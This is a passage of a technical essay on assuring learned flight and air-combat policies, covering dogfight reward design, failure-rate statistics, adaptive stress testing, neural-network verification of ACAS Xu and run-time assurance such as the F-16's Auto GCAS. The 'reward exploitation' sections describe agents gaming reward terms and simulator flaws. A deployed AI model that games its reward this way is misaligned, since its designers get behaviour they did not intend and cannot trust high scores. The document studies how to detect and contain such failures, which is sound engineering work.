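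Those attacks make sense under the contest's rules. An aircraft with its opponent in its sights did damage at a rate per second of

D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for distances d between 500 and 3,000 feet

An attacker at 500 feet did damage five times as fast as one at 2,500 feet, so the rules rewarded most a position that any sensible minimum-distance rule would forbid. Two jets flying head-on at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet per second, so at 500 feet they are less than four-tenths of a second from colliding. Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision.

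Defense News reports that the agents that won all five fights had not yet been trained in safety guidelines, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet, or in combat training rules. Engineers added the structural limits before live flights began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents also received exact data about their opponent. DeMay and colleagues, who helped run the contest, list this "perfect state information" among its unrealistic features, though the organisers designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to give him matching information.

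Five wins are also weak evidence of fighting skill. An agent that would win only 55 percent of such fights in the long run would still win all five about one time in 20. The contest served its purpose, which was to find out whether software could learn to dogfight at all, but the 5–0 result did not show that the agent was ready to share airspace with other aircraft. DARPA (2020) described the next step as testing algorithms and measuring pilots' trust on actual aircraft.

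### When high reward means bad behaviour

Reward exploitation happens when a policy earns high reward in a way its designers did not want. It happens because training increases the reward the designers specified, which never captures everything they meant.

Pope and colleagues' agent illustrates this mechanism. One of its networks earned reward for pointing at the opponent from behind. The two "shooter" networks had a simpler reward term that depended only on how closely the aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent, whichever way the opponent faced. They learned to attack from every side, including head-on. This is a mild case, because the head-on attacks helped win fights and the team kept them. The same behaviour would become a serious fault if the agent flew a real aircraft near people.

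DeMay and colleagues warn that hand-designed reward terms are "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They prefer a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts easy and gradually turns into the real one, so that the agent can learn from the final score alone. Simpler rewards may not solve the problem, though. In version 10 of their agent, Pope and colleagues had one network choose between three others and rewarded it only for making gun attacks and avoiding the opponent's. Version 10 scored 91 on wins minus losses, against 134 for version 9b, and had three altitude losses. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the reward may not fully explain the worse result.

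Engineers can't tell from the reward alone whether a policy is exploiting it, because exploitation raises the reward just as real improvement does. They have to compare the reward with measures that weren't used in training. If interventions or near misses rise along with the reward, something has gone wrong. Engineers should also watch the flights. Pope and colleagues adjusted the rewards after experts, including a former pilot, viewed a few playbacks. Watching a few flights catches habits that show up in most fights but will usually miss something that happens once in a thousand.

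### What a clean record proves

Rare failures need statistics. Suppose a policy fails at an unknown rate p per run. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would finish without a failure.

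| Clean runs | What they support, at 95 percent confidence | Time on a single real-time simulator, at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 1 failure in 10 runs | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | Below about 1 in 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percent | 250 hours, or about 10 days |
| 300,000 | Below about 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 hours, or nearly 3 years |
| 30 million | Below about 1 in 10 million | 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years |

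Version 9b's 300 fights without an altitude loss would thus support a rate below about 1 percent, but only if the way it was selected did not make its record look better than its true performance. Search, citing Air Force Test Center guidance, classes a likelihood of one in 10 as high, one in 10,000 as medium and one in 10 million as negligible. He does not say whether these are per flight or per hour, so the comparison is rough, but demonstrating the "negligible" level would take about 30 million runs without a failure. Simulators that run faster than real time make large numbers of runs practical. A thousand copies at ten times real speed would finish 300,000 five-minute runs in two and a half hours.

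One failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. If engineers then retrain the policy, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different policy. Simulated flights used for training are not test evidence for the same reason. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the X-62A's agents learned from "billions" of simulations, but the policy was changing throughout them.

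The runs must also be independent. If a repeatable policy flies the same scenario a thousand times from the same start, with the same wind and the same opponent, it produces the same result every time. Pope and colleagues' 50 mirrored starting positions were sensible for comparing candidates, but they were not 100 random draws from all possible fights.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The bound applies only to the mix of situations the simulator generates, and changing that mix can greatly change the failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes results for ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, about 1.7 in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. In another set of 100,000 encounters, 1.9 in 100 did. Both sets used the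 same version of the software, but the rates differed by a factor of more than 100.

A policy's overall failure rate is the sum of its failure rates in each kind of situation, each multiplied by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a policy always fails when an opponent dives steeply past it towards the ground. If that dive occurs in 1 in 100,000 simulated runs but 1 in 100 real sorties, it will cause failures 1,000 times as often in reality as in simulation. If the simulator never produces the dive, no number of runs will expose the fault. Without a proof that covers every input, engineers have to search for such cases.

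### Searching for failures on purpose

Adaptive stress testing does this with a second program that acts as the policy's adversary. At each step it chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or another aircraft's turns, and it learns which sequences make the system fail. Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are absurd enough, so the program looks for the likeliest failure. With x_t for the disturbance at step t and s_t for the state of the simulation, it tries to

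maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

Here p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of each disturbance. Lee and colleagues use it to define a reward for the adversary. At every step the adversary receives log p(x_t | s_t), so an unusual disturbance reduces the reward more than an ordinary one. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus if there was a failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance if there wasn't. The penalty steers it closer to failure in later runs. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward.

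For example, if gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust x standard deviations from the average adds −x²/2 to the reward, leaving aside a constant. One gust of four standard deviations lowers the reward by 8, while ten gusts of one standard deviation each lower it by 5 in total. If both sequences end in a collision and take the same number of steps, the one with ten smaller gusts is about 20 times (e³) as likely, so engineers should worry about it first.

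The method comes from the testing of ACAS X. Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. In one experiment, they searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, varying how each pilot flew when no warning was in force, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft swapped altitudes during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to react to a first warning. In one of these, an aircraft told to climb had sunk below the other by the time its pilot responded, so it climbed back into the other's path. The team judged some of the other cases very unlikely in practice and reported its findings to the developers.

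The figure of 18 in 100 does not measure how often ACAS X fails, because the search was trying to make it fail and the encounters began on conflicting paths. The search also did not prove the other 82 encounters safe, since, as Lee and colleagues note, it may have missed failures. A team needs adaptive stress testing to find faults and random runs to estimate how often failures occur.

The search doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, so it is well suited to neural networks and to contractor software that operators can't inspect. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the ACAS X simulator was too complicated to control piece by piece, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead. A seed determines the sequence of "random" numbers, so engineers who keep the seeds can reproduce a failure exactly and add it to their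 regression set.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems in parallel and searches for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. After retraining a policy, a team can use it to find where the new policy is worse than the old one.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive stress test of a learned air-combat policy, though *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. The closest recent work uses other kinds of guided search. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), a neural network predicts how close an autonomous drone will come to the obstacles in a proposed test, and engineers save simulation time by running only the promising tests. This raised the share of critical tests from about 10 percent of those run to 42 percent. The predictions worked less well for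 missions with differently shaped flight paths. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports more than halving the testing effort, compared with random tests, by trying the failure-prone parts of the input range first, but its agents were not aircraft.

Evaluations of these tools can overstate their success. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that some evaluations reuse failures recorded during training, which the finished agent may no longer commit, while others start from known failures and find the same ones again. Its remedy, which a combat test team should also adopt, is to rerun every case on the final agent and count only new failures.

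Adaptive stress testing is also harder to apply to dogfights because no record exists of how enemy pilots will fly against drones that is comparable to the data used for ACAS X. There, the probabilities of pilots' manoeuvres came from a statistical model built on extensive radar data covering US airspace. Engineers can guess the probabilities of an enemy pilot's manoeuvres, but the failure identified as most likely then depends on that guess. They could reasonably search under several different models of the opponent and prioritise failures that appear in all of them.

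### Why the real aircraft behaves differently

Testing a policy in every simulated condition does not remove the simulation-to-flight gap, the difference between how the policy behaves in the simulator and on the real aircraft. The crews of the first X-62A flights reported such differences. An idealised simulator can also hide differences between candidate controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026) compared three flight control systems for an interceptor, two of which used learned policies. They performed almost identically under ideal conditions, but a fully learned controller clearly outperformed the others once the simulation included a radar signal bent by the nose cone, an evading target and errors in the aerodynamic model.

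One cause of the gap between simulation and flight is error in the aerodynamic model. If the simulated wing keeps its lift at an angle of attack where the real wing would lose it, the policy may learn turns that depend on lift the real aircraft won't have. This is also reward exploitation, but through a flaw in the simulator instead of a flaw in the reward.

An aircraft rolling at 200 degrees per second turns a further 20 degrees during a control delay of a tenth of a second. A policy trained without delay will stop the roll late, respond late to the overshoot and correct too far the other way, which can build into an oscillation.

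Sensor noise does the most harm when software calculates rates of change. If each position measurement can be off by 10 feet in either direction, two readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart could differ by 20 feet when nothing has moved, which looks like a speed of 1,000 feet per second. Pope and colleagues experimented with giving their networks the change between readings, but the AlphaDogfight agents did not encounter this problem because the contest simulator added no noise.

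Finally, a policy may switch its commands faster than the aircraft can follow. The contest simulator gave no reward for flying smoothly, and simulated control surfaces do not wear out. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a learned controller that outperformed a conventional one and hit the limits of its control surfaces far less often. Its commands still made small, constant oscillations, even though its training limited how fast the surfaces could move. A test team that looked only at tracking error would have passed it, so the team should also measure how often each command reverses. Engineers can also add a penalty for large changes between consecutive commands.

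### Closing the gap and checking the result

The most common remedy is to vary the simulator during training, which engineers call domain randomisation. In each training flight the computer draws new values for the aircraft's weight, lift, delays and sensor errors. With ξ for one such set of values and R(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π earns under it, training looks for the policy that maximises

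the average of R(π, ξ) over all the ξ drawn

When the simulator varies lift between training flights, a policy that relies on one exact lift value scores badly on most of them. In the adversarial version, a second program picks the model errors that hurt the policy most, so training targets the worst case instead of the average. In both versions, engineers must choose the range of errors. The real aircraft may fall outside a range that is too narrow, while a range that is too wide may make the policy overly cautious because it has learned to handle aircraft that could never exist.

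Engineers test the policy on values absent from training, both inside and outside the training range. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test, with 1,000 simulated flights per set, in which a control surface jams at a random moment. Some of the jammed positions lie between those used in training. In a further test, the surface flutters for a while, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second, a kind of fault absent from training. The tests record both the average and the largest deviation from the planned path. Recording the largest deviation is wise because a good average can hide one flight that went badly wrong.

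Some policies instead learn to infer what has changed and adjust during the flight. In *MAVEN* (2026), one policy flew a real quadrotor around the same seven-waypoint course three times without landing, while the quadrotor's mass changed. The experimenters also fitted a propeller that produced less thrust, and moved it to a different rotor for each set of trials so that the policy could not succeed by assuming which rotor was weak. The quadrotor kept flying safely at high speed. Real flights are much better evidence than more simulation, but Search cautions that simulations of small drones probably can't support conclusions about fighters, because the aircraft differ in speed and manoeuvrability, and the same caution should apply to real flights of small drones.

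Engineers measure the real system's delay between a sensor reading and the resulting movement of the control surface, then add that delay, with some variation, to the simulated data. They can test the policy by increasing the delay step by step until the simulated aircraft begins to oscillate or exceed its limits. If the real aircraft's delay is 60 milliseconds and these problems start at 70, the margin is too small.

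The third remedy is to match the model to flight data. A pilot flies set manoeuvres, instruments record the response, and engineers adjust the aerodynamic model until it reproduces the recording. Flight time is expensive, so the choice of manoeuvres matters. *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) tests a planner that picks the next manoeuvre during the sortie. In each sortie, a pilot flew a simulated F-16C in X-Plane 12 through three standard manoeuvres and then seven that the planner had selected, all of them smooth pulls and pushes from 15,000 feet. The method still needs a trial on a real aircraft.

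Engineers check the model by keeping some manoeuvres out of the fitting and seeing whether it predicts them, because a model can reproduce the data it was fitted to and still be wrong elsewhere. Data from gentle pitching at 15,000 feet, for example, reveal little about a hard rolling turn at 2,000 feet. Engineers should therefore compare the flight conditions in the data with those the policy actually reaches, and treat simulated results outside the overlap as weaker evidence.

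### Flight software and hardware in the loop

Research simulators usually run a convenient copy of the agent rather than its flight version. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the flight version, with its interface code, to the simulated aircraft. This exposes simple but dangerous mistakes, such as sending the network an altitude in metres when its input should be in feet. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, that software runs on the flight computer, which exchanges data with the simulation through the aircraft's real connections. Under these conditions, messages arrive late, processors heat up, and arithmetic may round differently. Pope and colleagues saw wins become losses when the agent ran on different graphics processors, so engineers should not assume that results from the training computers will hold on the flight computer.

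DeMay and colleagues used their simplest opponents to confirm that commands passed through the simulation at the right frequency, which is easier to see when the other aircraft flies straight. Engineers can then feed the same inputs to the research version and the flight version and compare the commands one by one before moving on to full engagements.

Hardware cannot run faster than real time, so a single rig running continuously would need about ten days for 3,000 five-minute fights and nearly three years for 300,000. Most of the statistical evidence therefore has to come from software, and the hardware runs have to show that the software results still apply. Engineers would do best to use rig time on a random sample of ordinary scenarios, every failure the searches found, and the runs that came closest to a limit.

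The X-62A programme followed this general course. According to Kohler, an Air Force Research Laboratory official described using a digital test environment, the X-62A to explore new behaviours quickly, and uncrewed aircraft for final validation. Johns Hopkins APL reports that the team began a battery of tests in April 2024 for a 2 May flight that carried the Secretary of the Air Force. Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that agents moved to live flight only when they were routinely safe in simulation. He did not give the number of runs or the failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether "routinely" meant one failure in 100 or one in 100,000.

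## Proving properties of the network

Simulation can bound a policy's failure rate only for the situations the simulator generates. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including untested ones, so it supports a failure rate of zero there. But engineers have to make the claim narrow enough to express mathematically.

They call such a claim a property. A typical one has the form

for every x in X, N(x) ≤ c

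X might contain every state in which a wingman is 300 to 500 feet from its lead and closing at up to 10 feet per second. N(x) might be the throttle command, and c might be 80 percent.

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample (an input that violates the property). An incomplete method sometimes returns "unknown", which is inconvenient, but an unsound method is dangerous because people stop looking for faults they believe it has ruled out.

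### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output u:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

u = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that u never exceeds 1.6. The simplest way to check it is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and highest possible value through each step. As x runs from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so h₁ lies in [0, 1]. Likewise h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives u in [0, 2], which doesn't prove the requirement because the upper bound exceeds 1.6.

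The true range of u is [0.5, 1], so the requirement holds easily. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x. It allows h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 together, but h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0.

Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 fixes this:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
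| 0.5 to 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] |

Both upper bounds are below 1.6, and the two halves cover every permitted x, so the proof is complete. Bound propagation means passing bounds through the network layer by layer. Branching means splitting a case that the bounds cannot settle, and a branch-and-bound tool alternates between the two. If the requirement had been u ≤ 0.9, the search would eventually have found a counterexample, such as x = 1, instead of a proof.

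Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of a pair of numbers, a tool can keep a straight line in x above and below each neuron. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives h₁ ≤ x. Since 1 − x is never negative here, h₂ is exactly 1 − x, and so

u ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1

For the lower bound, max(0, z) is never less than z/2, so h₁ ≥ x − 0.5 and u ≥ 0.5. The lines recover the true range without any splitting because the x in one neuron cancels the x in the other. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and 1/2 works best here. In a larger network, the lines fit less closely and the slopes are harder to choose.

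Each ReLU neuron is either "on", passing its value through, or "off", returning zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the rest is ordinary linear algebra, but branching on n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

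### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu tells the aircraft to make a "weak" turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a "strong" turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified flight computers. Engineers trained 45 small networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network handled one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft would lose vertical separation.

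Each network had 300 hidden neurons and five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds). It scored the five possible advisories and selected the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

Reluplex looks for an input that would break the property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It first lets some neurons violate the max(0, …) rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repeated repairs have failed, and it often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

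The team then checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time for runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
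| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

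Reluplex ran 171 checks across all ten properties. It proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

The last refutation in the table exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to imitate. The team had already seen signs of this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations of "never the worst-scored advice" instead revealed a fault in the requirement, because the behavior it ruled out was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away.

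A proved property can also guarantee less than its wording suggests. The property about an intruder straight ahead covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They would meet in less than a second, so a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help. The proof shows that no network advises "clear of conflict" in this situation, but not that following the advice would prevent a collision.

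The time a proof takes depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. For one starting point, they proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in any input (on the network's own scale) would do so. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### Current tools

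Developers of verification tools compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. In both years, the best tools propagated linear bounds on graphics processors and branched where the bounds were too loose. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, automatically makes its bounds as tight as it can, much as we did by choosing a slope of a half in the hand-worked example. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track.

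The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, as 186 separate problems. The organisers allow 116 seconds for each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. Other problems involve an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of their properties are easier to check than the network's size suggests because they let only a single pixel change. Factors other than size also make verification difficult. In a separate trial on image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5 percent of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

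Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. The runner-up, which its developers call "vibe-coded" (an AI model wrote code from their prompts), had none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify. Until then, a test team would be wise to run two unrelated tools on any property that matters.

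Rounding is another problem because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while flight computers round every result. In 2026 the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that broke a limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as 1.59 when the requirement is 1.6.

### From one command to a flight

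All the results so far come from open-loop verification, which covers a single pass through a network. In flight, each command changes the aircraft's state, which becomes part of the network's next input. Closed-loop verification covers the network and the aircraft together over many cycles.

The ACAS Xu prototype shows why closed-loop checks are necessary. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a check that worked backwards from unsafe states and found the compressed system unsafe. In one encounter, the networks advised "weak right" for nine seconds as the distance between the aircraft fell from about 4,200 to 2,500 feet, before advising a stronger turn. Each of those commands could satisfy a sensible open-loop property.

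The usual method is reachability analysis:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as every height within 10 feet of the assigned one.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound every state the aircraft could reach by the next cycle under those commands.
4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the chosen period.

If none of the computed sets of reachable states contains an unsafe state, the aircraft stays safe throughout the period from every starting state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, built such a method from existing network verifiers and applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. The computed sets must contain every state the aircraft could reach, but they usually contain extra ones too, so an overlap with the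 unsafe region may be a false alarm.

The extra states accumulate from one cycle to the next. Suppose an aircraft has a height error e of up to 10 feet either way, and its controller removes half the error in each cycle, so that u = −e/2 and the next error is e + u. After ten cycles, the true error is at most a hundredth of a foot. Plain interval arithmetic treats e and u as unrelated, so it adds the range −10 to 10 to the range −5 to 5 and gets −15 to 15. The computed range grows by half in each cycle and reaches about 577 feet either way after ten.

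The first bound on the hand-worked network was too loose for the same reason, but here each cycle starts from the previous cycle's overestimate, so the error grows. Modern tools prevent most of this growth by keeping formulas that link the command to the state. Each formula is still an approximation, and its error margin carries into the next cycle.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. Four of the problems involve aircraft or spacecraft:

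| Problem | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and holds it | 12 | 5 seconds, 50 cycles | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Airplane keeps its attitude and sideways position within limits | 12 | 2 seconds, 20 cycles | Three tools refuted it in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Aircraft stays at least 100 feet above or below an intruder | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 seconds, 10 cycles | Proved or refuted in under half a second, depending on the descent rate |
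| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 seconds, 40 cycles | Neither proved nor refuted |

The airplane result shows how quickly these tools can find a failure when there is one. It provides little evidence about real aircraft, because the model sets its mass and gravity to 1 and treats the aerodynamic forces as part of the control forces.

The collision-avoidance result depends on how the pilot responds. With the least helpful permitted response, the aircraft passed with an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second and failed at 22.5. With a middling response, it passed at 22.5 and failed at 25.5. The rule counts any vertical gap under 100 feet as a failure while the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so these failures aren't predicted collisions.

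The docking problem is the most relevant to combat policies because its controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the form of the speed limit, which varies with distance. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

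The way a policy is trained can make its properties easier to prove. In a navigation problem, one controller was trained on single states, as is usual, and another on sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and about 2 seconds to verify the second. Programmes should therefore decide before training starts whether they intend to prove anything about the policy.

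Some methods prove properties without a time limit. They divide the possible states into cells, find every command the network might give in each cell, and record which cells the aircraft could enter next. If no chain of cells leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one, the property holds for as long as the aircraft operates. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses such cells to check whether a taxiing aircraft could leave the runway. This is manageable because the aircraft's state has only two variables, its sideways position and its heading, whereas 12 variables with ten divisions each would produce a trillion cells.

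The taxiing controller works from camera images, and nobody can specify every image the camera might capture. The study therefore trained a second network to generate the image for each position, and verified the two networks together. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. An agent that reads live infrared data, as some X-62A agents have done, would raise the same difficulty. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies the same taxiing task and reports that some of its checks were difficult for the best open-loop tools.

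### How far this is from a fighter

None of the 12 closed-loop problems uses an F-16. *BEACON* (2024) includes an F-16 model with 16 nonlinear equations and tests whether the ground-collision-avoidance system could let the aircraft hit the ground. But it searches for failures, as adaptive stress testing does, and does not attempt a proof.

Verification tools are still far from handling the dogfighting agent that Pope and colleagues built, which has 12,288 hidden neurons in each manoeuvring network and runs for 15,000 cycles in a full fight. The controllers in the closed-loop comparison had at most a thousand neurons, and the quadrotor proof covered 50 cycles. One problem, balancing a pole on a cart, does run at the agent's rate of 50 cycles a second, but it lasts only ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove it, and only after its developers cut each starting range to 40 percent of its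 width. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one cycle to the next, would be even harder to verify because every number in the memory becomes another state variable. A memory of 128 numbers would turn a 12-variable problem into one with 140.

Faster computers may narrow that gap, but engineers will still have to define the property they want to prove. "Gains an advantage over the opponent" needs a definition of advantage, and under any definition the property will be false for some starting positions, because some fights are already lost. The opponent's freedom to manoeuvre also makes proof difficult. At 800 feet per second, an adversary can travel 8,000 feet in ten seconds. If the analysis allows it to turn in any direction, the reachable set soon fills much of the surrounding sky and overlaps the policy's own aircraft. Engineers can restrict the opponent to plausible manoeuvres,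 but then the proof holds only against opponents who keep to them.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model. Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee applies only if the aircraft's real motion stays within the bounds they assume. Engineers can widen those bounds to cover gusts and aerodynamic uncertainty, but this enlarges the set of possible aircraft states at every step, and eventually the set is too large to prove anything.

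These objections are strong against any plan to prove that a combat policy is safe or competent as a whole, but they matter much less for small networks and narrow claims. An open-loop property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so proving it doesn't require a model of the aircraft or an opponent. A test team could try to prove that a policy never commands more than a set g at high speed, or that a 10-foot error in measured position never shifts the elevator command by more than 5 percent. If the tool times out, the team has lost some computing time and can still test the policy.

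Retraining cancels a proof about the network just as it cancels a simulated record, but a computer can repeat the proof overnight. The format in which the competition's tools read properties now lets a property mention two networks at once, so engineers can write the question that retraining raises:

for every x in X, |N_new(x) − N_old(x)| ≤ 0.05

A proof would show that any larger change can occur only for inputs outside X, and a counterexample would give the team a situation to fly in the simulator. The method takes a lot of computation because the tool has to handle the neurons of both networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues managed a similar side-by-side comparison only on small networks.

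The safety layer is the best candidate for proof because it is usually much simpler than the policy, and its rules are already written as limits on distance, height and speed. If engineers prove that it keeps the aircraft within those limits whatever command it receives, they don't have to verify the large network for that purpose.

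## Limiting the policy in flight

Simulation and proof cannot give test teams full confidence in a learned policy. Teams would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to support a rate of about one failure in a billion hours, which commercial aviation calls "extremely improbable". They therefore also use run-time assurance to limit what the policy can do to the aircraft.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof gets no harder as the policy grows more complex. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) makes a similar case for spacecraft, where the filter lets designers isolate unverified parts. Engineers still need some evidence that the policy itself is reasonably safe. On a crewed test aircraft, a safety pilot can take over if both the policy and the filter fail.

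### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 has carried a mechanism of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014 to protect human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

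Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled 5 g. When that path comes within a buffer of the terrain on the stored map, the system flies the manoeuvre. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The logic is the same whether a person or a neural network put the aircraft into the dive.

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere, and the third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In those conditions the aircraft has no automatic protection against hitting the ground.

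Pilots cared a great deal about interference. One said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers don't count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground.

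The ranking still makes sense for an uncrewed jet, even though no pilot is aboard to be annoyed by a needless pull-up, because the maneuver could fly the jet into an aircraft above it.

### Switching to a backup

Auto GCAS is an example of the switching design, which engineers call a simplex architecture. It has a monitor that watches for danger, a backup controller that flies a simple recovery, and a rule for choosing between the backup and the policy. In a common version, the computer repeats these steps every cycle:

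1. Predict where the policy's command would take the aircraft by the next cycle.
2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from there.
3. Pass the policy's command on if the simulated recovery stays within every limit and ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a level circle in clear airspace.
4. Otherwise, fly the backup.

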